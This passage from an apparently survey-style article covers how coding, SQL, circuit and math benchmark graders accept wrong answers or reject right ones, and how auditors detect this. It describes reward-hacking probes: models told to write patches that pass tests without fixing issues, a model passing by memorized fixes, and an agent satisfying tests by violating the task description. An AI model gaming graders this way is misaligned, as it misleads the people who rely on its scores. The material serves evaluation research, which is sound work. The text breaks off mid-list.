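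### Faults that survived human review

Three software engineers vetted each task in SWE-bench Verified, partly to remove tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

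| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests check behaviour that the description does not ask for | 18.8% | The developers fixed three bugs at once, and the description covers one of them |
| Other | 5.1% | |

In the `get_annotation` task, a correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests check what it does.

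The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model had failed, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the 500, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may have the same faults. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the developers' fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. Unfair tests can therefore change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

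OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two reviews. Researchers working with investigating agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these figures and includes tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem on 9.4% of all tasks, and the researchers did so on 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two results are close, at roughly 25% for the engineers and 23% for the researchers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

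### Checking that the rejected patch is wrong

An auditor who writes a test to reject a particular patch needs to know that the patch is wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that this is easy to misjudge. The audit covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. For each task, a model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan then compared the code of each passing patch with that of the gold patch, and ran both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model chose.

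Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 tasks (28.6%). On three of these, every passing patch matched the developers' fix except for trivial code differences. On the other 11 (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the figure to 57.8%.

| Model writing the patches | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on an input that the issue describes |
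|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

When Rajan withheld the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the true fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the model could see what to avoid. If the repair takes only a line or two, the shortest passing patch is often the repair itself. The model may also have memorized some of the fixes.

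Some of the differing patches may be correct, so the middle column probably overstates how many tasks accept wrong patches. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found clearly wrong ones on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5, so the last column is a safer guide for that model, although it misses patches that fail only on inputs the issue does not mention.

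Comparing scores is a poor substitute for checking the patches. If an audit has correctly identified tasks with weak tests, other models should pass those tasks more often. Rajan found that 134 public submissions passed the 14 tasks on Sonnet 4's uncorrected list 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But random lists of tasks had a gap at least as large 8% of the time, and removing the three false alarms from Sonnet 4's list cut its gap to 7.6 points. Sonnet 5.5's list had a gap of 28.6 points, mostly because a task that one model can pass is usually easier for other models too.

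### Running the test on the reference and on the wrong patch

Rajan next had Sonnet 4 write tests to catch the wrong patches, and ran each test on the gold patch. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, six crashed or did not run, and 65 failed, or 61.9% of the 105 with a clear result. One test from a related run expected Django's `escape` function to turn codes back into special characters, the reverse of what it does. Another gave a function the same argument twice.

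Rajan originally left it to a language model to judge, by reading each test, whether it would also fail on the wrong patch. Across four runs, the model approved 92 tests. Running them settled 61 of the approvals:

- 31 were right.
- 14 were wrong because the test also failed on the gold patch.
- 16 were wrong because the test passed on both patches and so caught nothing.

Running tests on the gold patch as a first step removed all 14 errors of the second kind, but 16 of the 42 approvals that could be checked in those runs were still wrong. In the run without this step, the model reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

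The checks can also fail silently. Rajan's program sent tests to the model for approval even when they had crashed or never run. An early script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then ran the tests. Rajan recommends treating a crashed or skipped test as a failure and stopping with an error if a patch does not apply completely.

The latest version of the audit, from November 2026, applies these checks to patches that agents produced in ordinary use. The largest source is SWE-smith, a set of training tasks whose makers released 5,016 successful attempts they had used to train an open coding agent. In a sample of 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference solution on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model reviewed this second group and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the sample, to be wrong. With a second model's review included,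 the share is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if either judgment is enough. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, so a test based on the reference would have penalized the better patch.

A wider search raised the number of wrong patches in the SWE-smith data to 324. Rajan obtained a witness test for 290 of them.

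| Source | Examined | Judged wrong | Wrong patches with a witness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, training data | 5,016 attempts | 324 | 290 |
| Open-SWE-Traces, training data | 384 attempts | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSWE, public leaderboard | 1,344 passing patches | 12 | 12 |

The DeepSWE row differs sharply from the TestJack audit in the previous section, which refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the task description. Two models both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all patches, and left 15 undecided. The two audits used different attempts, and Rajan left out nine tasks already known to accept wrong patches. Still, most of the gap probably comes from the standard of proof, since the 40% of patches with a visible difference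 is close to the 43.5% that TestJack refuted. Models made all of Rajan's final judgements on these patches, so we cannot tell from the audit which standard is closer to a human one.

Even these tests may be unfair, for example by requiring the exact wording of the reference solution's error message. When Rajan ran the new DeepSWE tests on all 437 passing patches for the eight tasks, the tests rejected the 12 confirmed patches and 19 others that nobody had reviewed.

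For scientific tasks, Rajan avoided much of this uncertainty by damaging the reference solution's outputs, for example by scaling or shuffling the numbers, and running the graders on the result. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Four could be fixed without rejecting the reference. The fifth accepted a map of magnetic properties with every value multiplied by 1.34, and fixing it requires someone who knows the field to decide how much error a valid method may have.

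### Using other correct programs as positive controls

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner version of CodeContests for training models to write fast programs, using accepted contest solutions as positive controls. A language model wrote generators for new inputs, and the expected outputs were those that human solutions agreed on. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests cut the average false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. But the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%, and on 20 problems it fell by more than half.

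Chambon and colleagues examined some of the problems by hand and found quite different causes.

| Problem | Correct solutions that still pass | Wrong solutions that pass, before and after | Cause of the lost correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 11.8% | 5.3% → 0% | Inputs too large for the time limit |
| 97 | 48.0% | 27.6% → 0% | Inputs that break the rules of the problem |
| 20 | 92.7% | 0% → 0% | Real bugs in solutions labeled correct |
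| 103 | 98.3% | 32.9% → 0% | Real bugs in three solutions labeled correct |

The false positive rate on problem 67 fell to zero, but only two of its 17 correct solutions still pass.

Chambon and colleagues therefore limit how many positive controls a new suite may lose. They first remove new tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions run out of time, or more than 40% crash or print a wrong answer. They also cap how many tests they may remove from each problem, so that they cannot rescue a bad suite by discarding most of it. They then keep the problem only if it meets three conditions:

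- The suite rejects at most 25% of the correct solutions.
- At least five correct solutions remain.
- Fewer than 5% of the wrong solutions pass.

The 25% limit is a compromise. A lower limit would discard difficult problems on which the new tests had exposed real bugs, and leave mostly easy ones. But under the 25% limit, a problem can lose a quarter of the solutions labeled correct without anyone checking whether they were wrong. The limit also protects common approaches better than rare ones. If 5% of contestants solved a problem in an unusual but valid way, the suite could reject all of their solutions and remain well within the limit. The rejected solutions would then no longer count as positive controls, so the remaining controls would all pass by construction and could not reveal the mistake.

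Repository tasks have far fewer controls. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* audits SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks for training agents. It collected 1,854 distinct patches that a small open model had written and that had passed the tests of 512 audited tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these patches without seeing the gold patches or the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models rejected it and a script gave one result on the original code and the gold patch, but another on the patch under review. Because the script has to show that the patch changed something that used to work, a patch isn't counted as wrong just for making a different choice about new behaviour. The rule also leaves out incomplete fixes that break nothing.

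By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undecided. Two of the researchers independently read 15 of the patches counted as wrong. One agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12. If the same rates held for the rest, 17% to 21% of the passing patches would be confirmed wrong, but 15 patches are too few for a precise correction.

The researchers turned the scripts into tests under a much stricter rule than the 25% limit. A new test had to accept the gold patch and every passing patch that did not count as wrong, including the undecided ones. They then ran the surviving tests on patches from later training runs and deleted any test that rejected even one patch that the two models had not both judged wrong. The final 493 tests covered 143 tasks and caught 264 of the 484 wrong patches. On patches not used to choose the tests, both models agreed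 with 96.1% of the rejections.

This caution rules out many useful tests. On one task from the data library Pydantic, five of seven passing patches were wrong, and the researchers built five tests to catch them. They discarded four because those tests also rejected patches on which the two models disagreed. The remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches. Another 81 tasks with wrong patches received no new tests, most often because every passing patch other than the gold patch was wrong, which left no independent control.

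### Writing an alternative fix

When there are no other correct patches, an auditor can rewrite the gold patch, as PROBE does, but this exposes only tests that depend on how the developers structured their code. To find tests that depend on the names, wording or behaviour the developers chose, the auditor needs a correct fix that uses different ones.

The SWE-Gym audit created such fixes systematically. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as a comparison of an error message with a stored text. The procedure covers the tests that a successful repair must turn from failing to passing:

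1. Each of the two models reads every assertion together with the issue, the gold patch and the surrounding code, and decides whether a correct fix could fail it. Neither model knows how often agents solve the task.
2. If either model suspects an assertion, a coding agent from each model family writes a fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the suspected detail.
3. The agent runs the tests on this alternative fix.
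4. The audit finds the task at fault if a suspected assertion rejects an alternative fix that the model family behind it considers reasonable. Where the families' initial ratings disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's fix and they debate the case.

One issue, for example, asked pandas to warn users about an outdated way of reading data. It did not give the wording, but the test required the developers' exact sentence. Both families' fixes gave a suitable warning in other words, so they failed. Another issue asked for one function to split long results into pages, but the test required the same change to a second function that the issue did not mention.

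Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091, or 55%, had a test that rejected an apparently correct fix. Both families supported the verdict on 963 of these tasks, and only one did on the other 128. About half of the faulty tests checked behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Unstated names or interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. (A task could have several faults.)

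The alternative fixes were rarely broken in other ways, since 98.3% of them passed all the tests of existing behaviour. It is harder to tell whether they are reasonable readings of the issue. For 810 tasks, fixes by both families failed the same test, but each family had judged only its own fix. On one task in the medical imaging library MONAI, the families examined the same evidence and still disagreed. The issue reported a bug with arrays that have no dimensions, and its example of the cause used a plain integer. The test also checked an integer, so whether the fix is reasonable depends on whether the example was part of the request.

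Two of the researchers checked 45 suspected assertions without knowing the audit's verdicts. They agreed that 33, or 73%, required something that neither the issue nor the code settles. These included all eight assertions from tasks that the small open model had never solved, and 25 of 37, or 68%, from tasks that it sometimes solved. If only 68% of all the verdicts were right, about 740 tasks, or 37%, would still have an unfair test. The researchers also checked 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept; one found a problem in three of them, and the other in one. The full procedure was also run on 79 randomly chosen tasks that had earlier been cleared without running an alternative fix, and it found faults in two. The audit therefore seems more likely to wrongly flag a fair test than to miss an unfair one.

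As in OpenAI's audit, the faults were concentrated in tasks that models fail. The audit of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks removed those whose tests rejected correct fixes, which were 74% of the tasks the small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that no model solves may therefore be unfair rather than difficult. A later section explains why this also matters for training.

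### Repairing the task description

An auditor who finds an unfair test can change the test, drop the task or add the missing requirement to the task description. The SWE-Gym researchers usually added the requirement. In one task, the issue asked for an error when a user removes a permission that does not exist, but the test required a particular error message. A small model solved this task in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the description, it solved the task in seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the model averaged 2.1 more successes in eight attempts. Its average stayed the same on 92 tasks that the researchers measured again without editing.

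Some of this gain may come from hints. On another task, the repair had to name the function that the test called, which also revealed where to make the change. The researchers discarded repairs that gave away too much or failed a second audit, and kept 184 of the 588 they attempted. They removed the tasks left without a repair and released 1,087 tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified.

Repairing SWE-Bench Pro relied more on people. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems that automated audits had reported. Through this review, earlier repairs and a final review, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. If a hidden test checked some behaviour of the reference solution, the description had to state that behaviour without revealing how the reference achieved it. In one task, the description said to use a folder's name, such as `Sample.app`, but the test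 expected `Sample`. The repaired description states that the program must remove the ending.

The engineers discarded tasks whose tests were wrong rather than rewriting the descriptions to match. To check a new description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the text alone. The team kept the new description only if this program passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence that the description is complete than an alternative fix by a model that has seen the gold patch, but it is still only one positive control.

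Over half of the repaired tasks (228 of 391) had problems with the grading set-up rather than the task wording. Some graders ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests counted, so correct patches failed because the machine ran out of time or memory. Others started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed. Running the reference solution will catch such a fault only if the fault occurs during that run.

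In the final set of 642 tasks, the reference solution passes every task and an empty patch fails every one. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, so very few can still be impossible. The repair did much less about weak tests. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and added one assertion to another task, but wrote no other new tests. When Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 accepted a wrong patch, and another 35 accepted a patch whose correctness the audit could not settle.

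## Checking programs by formal equivalence and formal specification

Bounded equivalence checking covers every input up to a stated size, while a test suite tries only a sample. The auditor writes one formula that combines what the submission does, what the reference solution does, and the claim that their outputs differ, with the input left as an unknown. A logic solver then looks for an input that makes the formula true. Any input it finds is a counterexample and works as a failing test. If it proves that there is none, the two programs agree on every input within the bound.

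The solver works with conditions such as "the number is greater than 1" rather than trying inputs one at a time, so a single step can rule out billions of inputs.

### A small case worked through

Database queries are a good target for formal checking because they are short and mostly have no loops. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The usual grader runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and accepts the model's query if both return the same rows. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for a database on which the two queries return different rows.

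In their simplest example, one query returns all ids above 1 and the other returns all ids above 2. Suppose the test database holds the ids 1 and 5. Both queries return 5, so the grader cannot tell them apart. If SpotIt considers only tables with a single row, its formula has one unknown id, *x*, and three conditions:

- The first query returns *x* if *x* > 1, and otherwise nothing.
- The second query returns *x* if *x* > 2, and otherwise nothing.
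- The two results differ.

Both queries return nothing when *x* is 1 or less, and both return *x* when it is above 2. The only solution is *x* = 2, so the solver returns a database containing the id 2.

Real queries need longer formulas. For example, SpotIt treats a date as three unknown numbers, with conditions that allow 29 February only in leap years. It starts with one-row tables and raises the limit to five rows, which keeps the counterexamples small enough to read. The formula may not match real database software exactly, so SpotIt also runs both queries on each database it finds. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this check, depending on the system that wrote the queries.

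### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems' answers to 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. They also reused each counterexample on the other systems' queries for the same question. The table shows the six systems that scored highest under the usual grader. The other four systems' ranks did not change.

| System | Original accuracy (rank) | Accuracy under SpotIt (rank) | Points lost | Share of accepted queries rejected |
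|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.32% (1) | 57.82% (4) | 13.5 | 19% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 59.13% (1) | 11.4 | 16% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 55.02% (6) | 14.3 | 21% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 59.00% (2) | 10.2 | 15% |
| CSC-SQL with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.17% (5) | 57.95% (3) | 11.2 | 16% |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% (6) | 55.80% (5) | 11.9 | 18% |

Across all ten systems, accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 11.3% to 14.2%, which does not match its own results table.)

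Many of these rejections happened because the reference query was wrong. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal results as "-" or "+-", so the reference query should exclude both, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. In SQL, the second half is a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only "-". On BIRD's test database, the reference query and a system's correct query both return 28 August 1989. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose result is "+-". The reference query returns that patient's birth date, and the system's query returns nothing. All ten systems disagreed with the reference on this question.

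Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the rejected queries from the system that had ranked first. The system was at fault in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%, which leaves about 64% with a faulty reference. If the same proportions hold for all 207 of its rejected queries, only about 54 were wrong. The system would then lose 3.5 points instead of 13.5, and about 5% of its accepted queries would be wrong instead of 19%. Because the sample is small, the 5% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. It could also be higher if the system's query and the reference were both wrong on some questions.

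When every system disagrees with the reference, the reference is usually faulty. All the systems disagreed with it on 36 questions. The reference was faulty on 31 of these, the question was ambiguous on three, and the systems were wrong on two.

### What the solver leaves undecided

SpotIt needs a bound because, as with mutants, no general procedure can decide whether two queries always agree. For example, one query might list customers with more than five orders and another those with more than six. If the orders table has at most five rows, both queries always return nothing, so the solver reports that they are equivalent. Such cases may be uncommon in BIRD. When Klopfenstein and colleagues raised the bound from one row to seven for one system, they found few new counterexamples beyond three rows.

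Unsupported operations are a bigger problem on harder benchmarks. SpotIt could encode 94% to 97% of the query pairs it examined from BIRD, but only 51% to 61% of those from the newer Spider 2.0. About half of the unsupported Spider 2.0 queries used window functions, which do things like rank rows. SpotIt does not reject a query if it cannot encode the pair or runs out of time, so its count of disagreements is a lower bound. It still rejected 8 of the 57 GPT-5 queries on Spider 2.0 that the usual grader had accepted.

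A solver cannot settle an ambiguous question either. Another BIRD question asks how many male patients had tests in a certain period and met some other conditions. One query counts patients and the other counts examinations, so their results differ when a patient has had more than one. The counterexample makes the ambiguity obvious, but someone still has to decide which count was intended.

### Comparing circuits

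Chip designers have long used equivalence checking. According to *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014), they most often use it to confirm that software has correctly translated a circuit description into logic gates. Some benchmarks now apply it to circuits that language models write. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), for example, counts a design as correct only if commercial tools prove it equivalent to the reference.

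*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) compared this kind of check with ordinary tests. Its benchmark takes circuits from Tiny Tapeout, a project that manufactures small open-source chip designs. It removes one module from a circuit and asks a model to recreate it from the rest of the circuit. To check the answer, a tool feeds the same inputs to the new module and the original, and compares every output. A solver then looks for an input that makes any output differ.

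This is enough for a circuit without memory. If a circuit has memory, its output also depends on earlier inputs, so the tool uses induction. It checks that the two modules agree after a reset, then that agreement in one clock cycle guarantees agreement in the next. Ghorab and colleagues limit the induction to 30 cycles and warn that it may miss a bug that takes longer to appear.

The tests that came with the circuits accepted 95% to 97% of the designs that compiled, but the equivalence check accepted far fewer. For Qwen3-Coder, the best of the 11 models, 86.8% of attempts compiled, but the tool proved only 23.4% of all attempts equivalent to the original, or about 27% of those that compiled. The tests were weak, since the median project had a single assertion and its tests exercised about 67% of the code.

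Some of the other 73% may have been correct. Ghorab and colleagues first ran the tool on each original module and an identical copy, and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks where it confirmed the two were equivalent. Even on those tasks, the tool may fail to match the original with a correct module written differently. The models also had no description of the missing module, so some may have made reasonable choices that differed from the original designer's, as coding agents do when an issue leaves something open.

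When there is no reference design, an auditor can compare designs from different models. *NoTB* (2026) does this with four model families. When it judged agreement by running tests, designs that all four agreed on were correct 43% to 84% of the time, depending on which model had written the tests. Proving the designs equivalent removes this dependence on the tests, but the models can still make the same mistake, as the programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

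### Using a proof to screen new checks

A solver can also screen the checks a language model writes. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and kept 68 that changed the circuit's behaviour but weren't caught by its tests. Claude Opus 5.5 compared recordings of the circuit's signals with the documentation and wrote hardware assertions, which are rules the signals must always obey.

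An assertion counted as a detection only if it met three conditions:

- The solver found a way to violate it on the circuit with the bug.
- The solver proved that the original circuit always obeys it.
- The situation it applies to can actually occur in the original circuit.

The third condition excludes rules that hold only because they never apply. Of 167 assertions, 71 met all three conditions and together caught 41 of the 68 bugs. Another 86 failed on the original circuit, and the remaining ten were inconclusive or did not distinguish the original circuit from the buggy one. Running tests on the original would not have removed all 86, because several failed in simulation only on the buggy circuit.

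The model did not invent most of the 86 false assertions. All 31 for the pattern generator came from a passage in the documentation that says disabling a channel resets it, but in the original circuit the channel keeps running until its pattern is complete. According to the documentation, then, the original circuit is wrong. The experiment rejected the assertions because it treated that circuit as correct, which was reasonable for finding the inserted bugs. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues point out that a real project has no bug-free version to compare with, so an engineer would have to review each failing assertion.

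### Preconditions and postconditions

Without relying on a reference program, a formal specification describes what a correct program must do. Its precondition defines the inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition defines how the output must relate to the input. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no item is larger.

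Programmers can prove that a program meets such a specification in languages such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, a solver does most of the proving, but someone has to supply an invariant for a loop, which is a statement that remains true on every pass. In `largest`, the invariant is that `best` is in the list and is at least as large as every item examined so far. The solver checks that this holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop has covered the whole list. The proof then covers lists of every length. In Lean, a person or model writes out more of the proof step by step, as the next section describes for mathematics.

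The proof is only as useful as the specification. Here is a sorting program in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and it requires the output `b` to be in ascending order. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which is in ascending order, so the program meets its specification. Adding further requirements one at a time rules out this program but still allows other incorrect ones.

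| Postcondition | A wrong output that it allows for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | None |

The last row requires the output to be a permutation of the input. In Dafny, this takes one more line, `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. Similarly, the function that looks for the largest number but starts at zero could pass if the postcondition required only that no item be larger than the result, because returning 0 for [-4, -1] would satisfy it.

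A bad precondition can similarly let wrong programs pass. If the sorting specification covered only lists that were already in order, a program that returned its input unchanged would meet it. If no input could satisfy the precondition, every program would meet the specification.

### Measuring the quality of specifications

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, define two ways in which a specification can go wrong. A sound specification admits only correct programs, and a complete one admits all of them. Write *P*(*x*) for the correct precondition on an input *x*, *Q*(*x*, *y*) for the correct postcondition on an output *y*, and *Q*′ for the postcondition under review. Then

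*Q*′ is sound if *P*(*x*) and *Q*′(*x*, *y*) together imply *Q*(*x*, *y*);

*Q*′ is complete if *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*) together imply *Q*′(*x*, *y*).

A sorting specification without the permutation requirement is complete but not sound, so using it as a grader produces false positives. A specification that accepts only one of the valid orders for a set of tasks is sound but not complete, and produces false negatives.

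For preconditions, the implications are reversed. One VERINA task is to remove the item at position *k* from a list, counting from zero, so *k* must be less than the length. A precondition that requires *k* to be less than the length minus one is unsound, because a program could then mishandle the last item and still pass. A precondition that allows *k* to equal the length is incomplete, because the program would then have to handle a position that does not exist.

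VERINA has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification that at least two of the researchers reviewed. An automatic prover first tries to show that a model's specification is sound and complete relative to the reviewed one. If the prover fails, the evaluation falls back on tests, with a median of five correct input-output pairs and 12 incorrect ones per task. Some specifications therefore count as correct only because no test exposed a fault.

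On VERINA's tasks, OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%. Given both the code and the specification, it proved that they matched in only 4.9% of cases, while Goedel Prover V2, a model specialized in proofs, did so in 11.2%. An auditor who rejected every program that o3 failed to prove correct would therefore have rejected about 95% of VERINA's own reference programs. Both models are from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

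Ye and colleagues also describe CLEVER, a similar benchmark with 161 problems taken from HumanEval. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) is broader, with tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and gives each of its collections a quality score out of 100. Most score above 90, including 97.7 for 677 Dafny tasks adapted from APPS, a set of programming problems. The defects it counts include near-duplicates and placeholder values. Placeholder values appear in 36 of those 677 tasks, and in one Verus collection, 150 of 440 files have problems with types that Verus allows only in specifications and proofs. A sorting specification without the permutation requirement has none of these defects, so a high score is weak evidence that the specifications require the right behavior.

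### Test verdicts and proof verdicts on the same designs

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 44.2% of the model-written hardware designs that passed the tests in RTLLM, a circuit benchmark, failed formal verification. If this figure includes designs that the tool merely could not prove correct, the share that are wrong is lower.

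In their own experiment, a language model translates a circuit's description into a formal specification, then builds the circuit in small steps, and Dafny has to verify each step. They then ran the finished circuits on the tests of three benchmarks with 236 problems in total. They audited the benchmarks and found 26 problems with defects that affected the verdict. In nine of these, the tests contradicted the description, so a design could pass only by departing from it. The table compares their system with MAGE, a system of agents that debugs its designs by running tests. Both used Gemini 4 Argon.

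| System | Passed, of 210 sound problems | Passed, of 9 contradictory problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proved designs, benchmark's tests hidden | 201 | 0 |
| MAGE, benchmark's tests hidden | 202 | 1 |
| MAGE, benchmark's tests visible | 210 | 8 |

Requiring a proof barely changed the number of designs that passed on the sound problems. On the contradictory problems, MAGE could see what the tests required and produced eight designs that passed by violating the description. The table doesn't show how many of MAGE's 210 other designs were wrong, because nobody tried to prove them correct.

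Another nine problems had unreliable tests. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) examines one of them, a circuit that slows down a clock signal. The description names the module `freq_diveven`, but the tests use `freq_divbyeven`. The tests also require the circuit to divide the frequency by six, a number the description never gives.

Li, Mandell and Pan still rely on an engineer to confirm that each specification matches the description. Their worked example shows why this check is needed. The circuit finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. To keep the example short, the researchers specified only that the greatest common divisor of the two stored numbers never changes, so a circuit that did nothing would satisfy the specification. They noticed the omission and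 proved separately that the numbers eventually become equal.

Proved designs can also reveal a gap in the description. For each of the eight ambiguous problems, Li, Mandell and Pan had the model list what the specification left open and build five different designs. At least two of the designs behaved differently on every problem, so an engineer can see that the description needs more detail.

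## Using a proof assistant to label mathematical answers and proofs

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based matcher checked a small model's answers to 500 competition problems. It accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has a 1/5 chance. The answer key gives 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the matcher rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction.

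Better rules would fix that case, but others are harder to fix. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) lists failures on stray punctuation, ranges in separate pieces and problems with several valid answers. In one case, the answer key and the model's answer described the same family of functions but used different letters and worded a condition differently. The open-source matcher Math-Verify rejected the answer, while OpenAI's o3 accepted it. *TinyV* (2025) names ordinary words in the answer or the key as the main cause of false negatives.

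Gupta and Joshi put the precision of rule-based matchers at 0.99 or more and their average recall at 0.86 to 0.93, so the matchers reject roughly 7% to 14% of correct answers. They also cite a count in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The two findings are compatible. If a matcher rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones, and the model is right 86% of the time, about 38% of the rejected answers will be correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that false negatives are a bigger problem with stronger models.

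An auditor can find some of these errors without a proof or a judge. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so if the matcher rejects it, the rejection is certainly a false negative. If the auditor instead changes the answer's meaning, any acceptance is certainly a false positive. These tests show which forms a matcher mishandles, but not how often models write them.

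False positives can be common if a matcher extracts answers poorly. Ray built several deliberately faulty graders, including one that took the first number in a response as the final answer. It accepted 83.2% of the wrong answers, but Ray generated those answers to exploit the fault, so the figure doesn't estimate the false positive rate of matchers in ordinary use. In a similar test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten responses contained the correct value but did not mark it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked answer.

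A language model acting as judge handles unusual formats better, but may accept too many wrong answers. On the 500 competition problems, a model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* divides the 168 by all 500 problems and reports 33.6%. But at least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge must have accepted at least 40% of those. In one example, it accepted a malformed response that had copied out a different sum from the one in the problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model judges were more accurate than matchers on fixed sets of answers, but easier to exploit during training.

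A matcher also cannot detect when a correct answer comes from poor reasoning. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) found models guessing the answers to olympiad problems without a rigorous argument.

### From an answer to a checked proof

A proof assistant can help with both kinds of error. Its simplest use is to prove that a rejected answer equals the key, as with one half and 0.5 in the first section. This shows that the answer is correct only if the key is correct, and some keys are wrong. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only 59.6% of the mathematics answers valid in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

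A more ambitious approach ignores the key and proves that the answer solves the problem. It has three steps:

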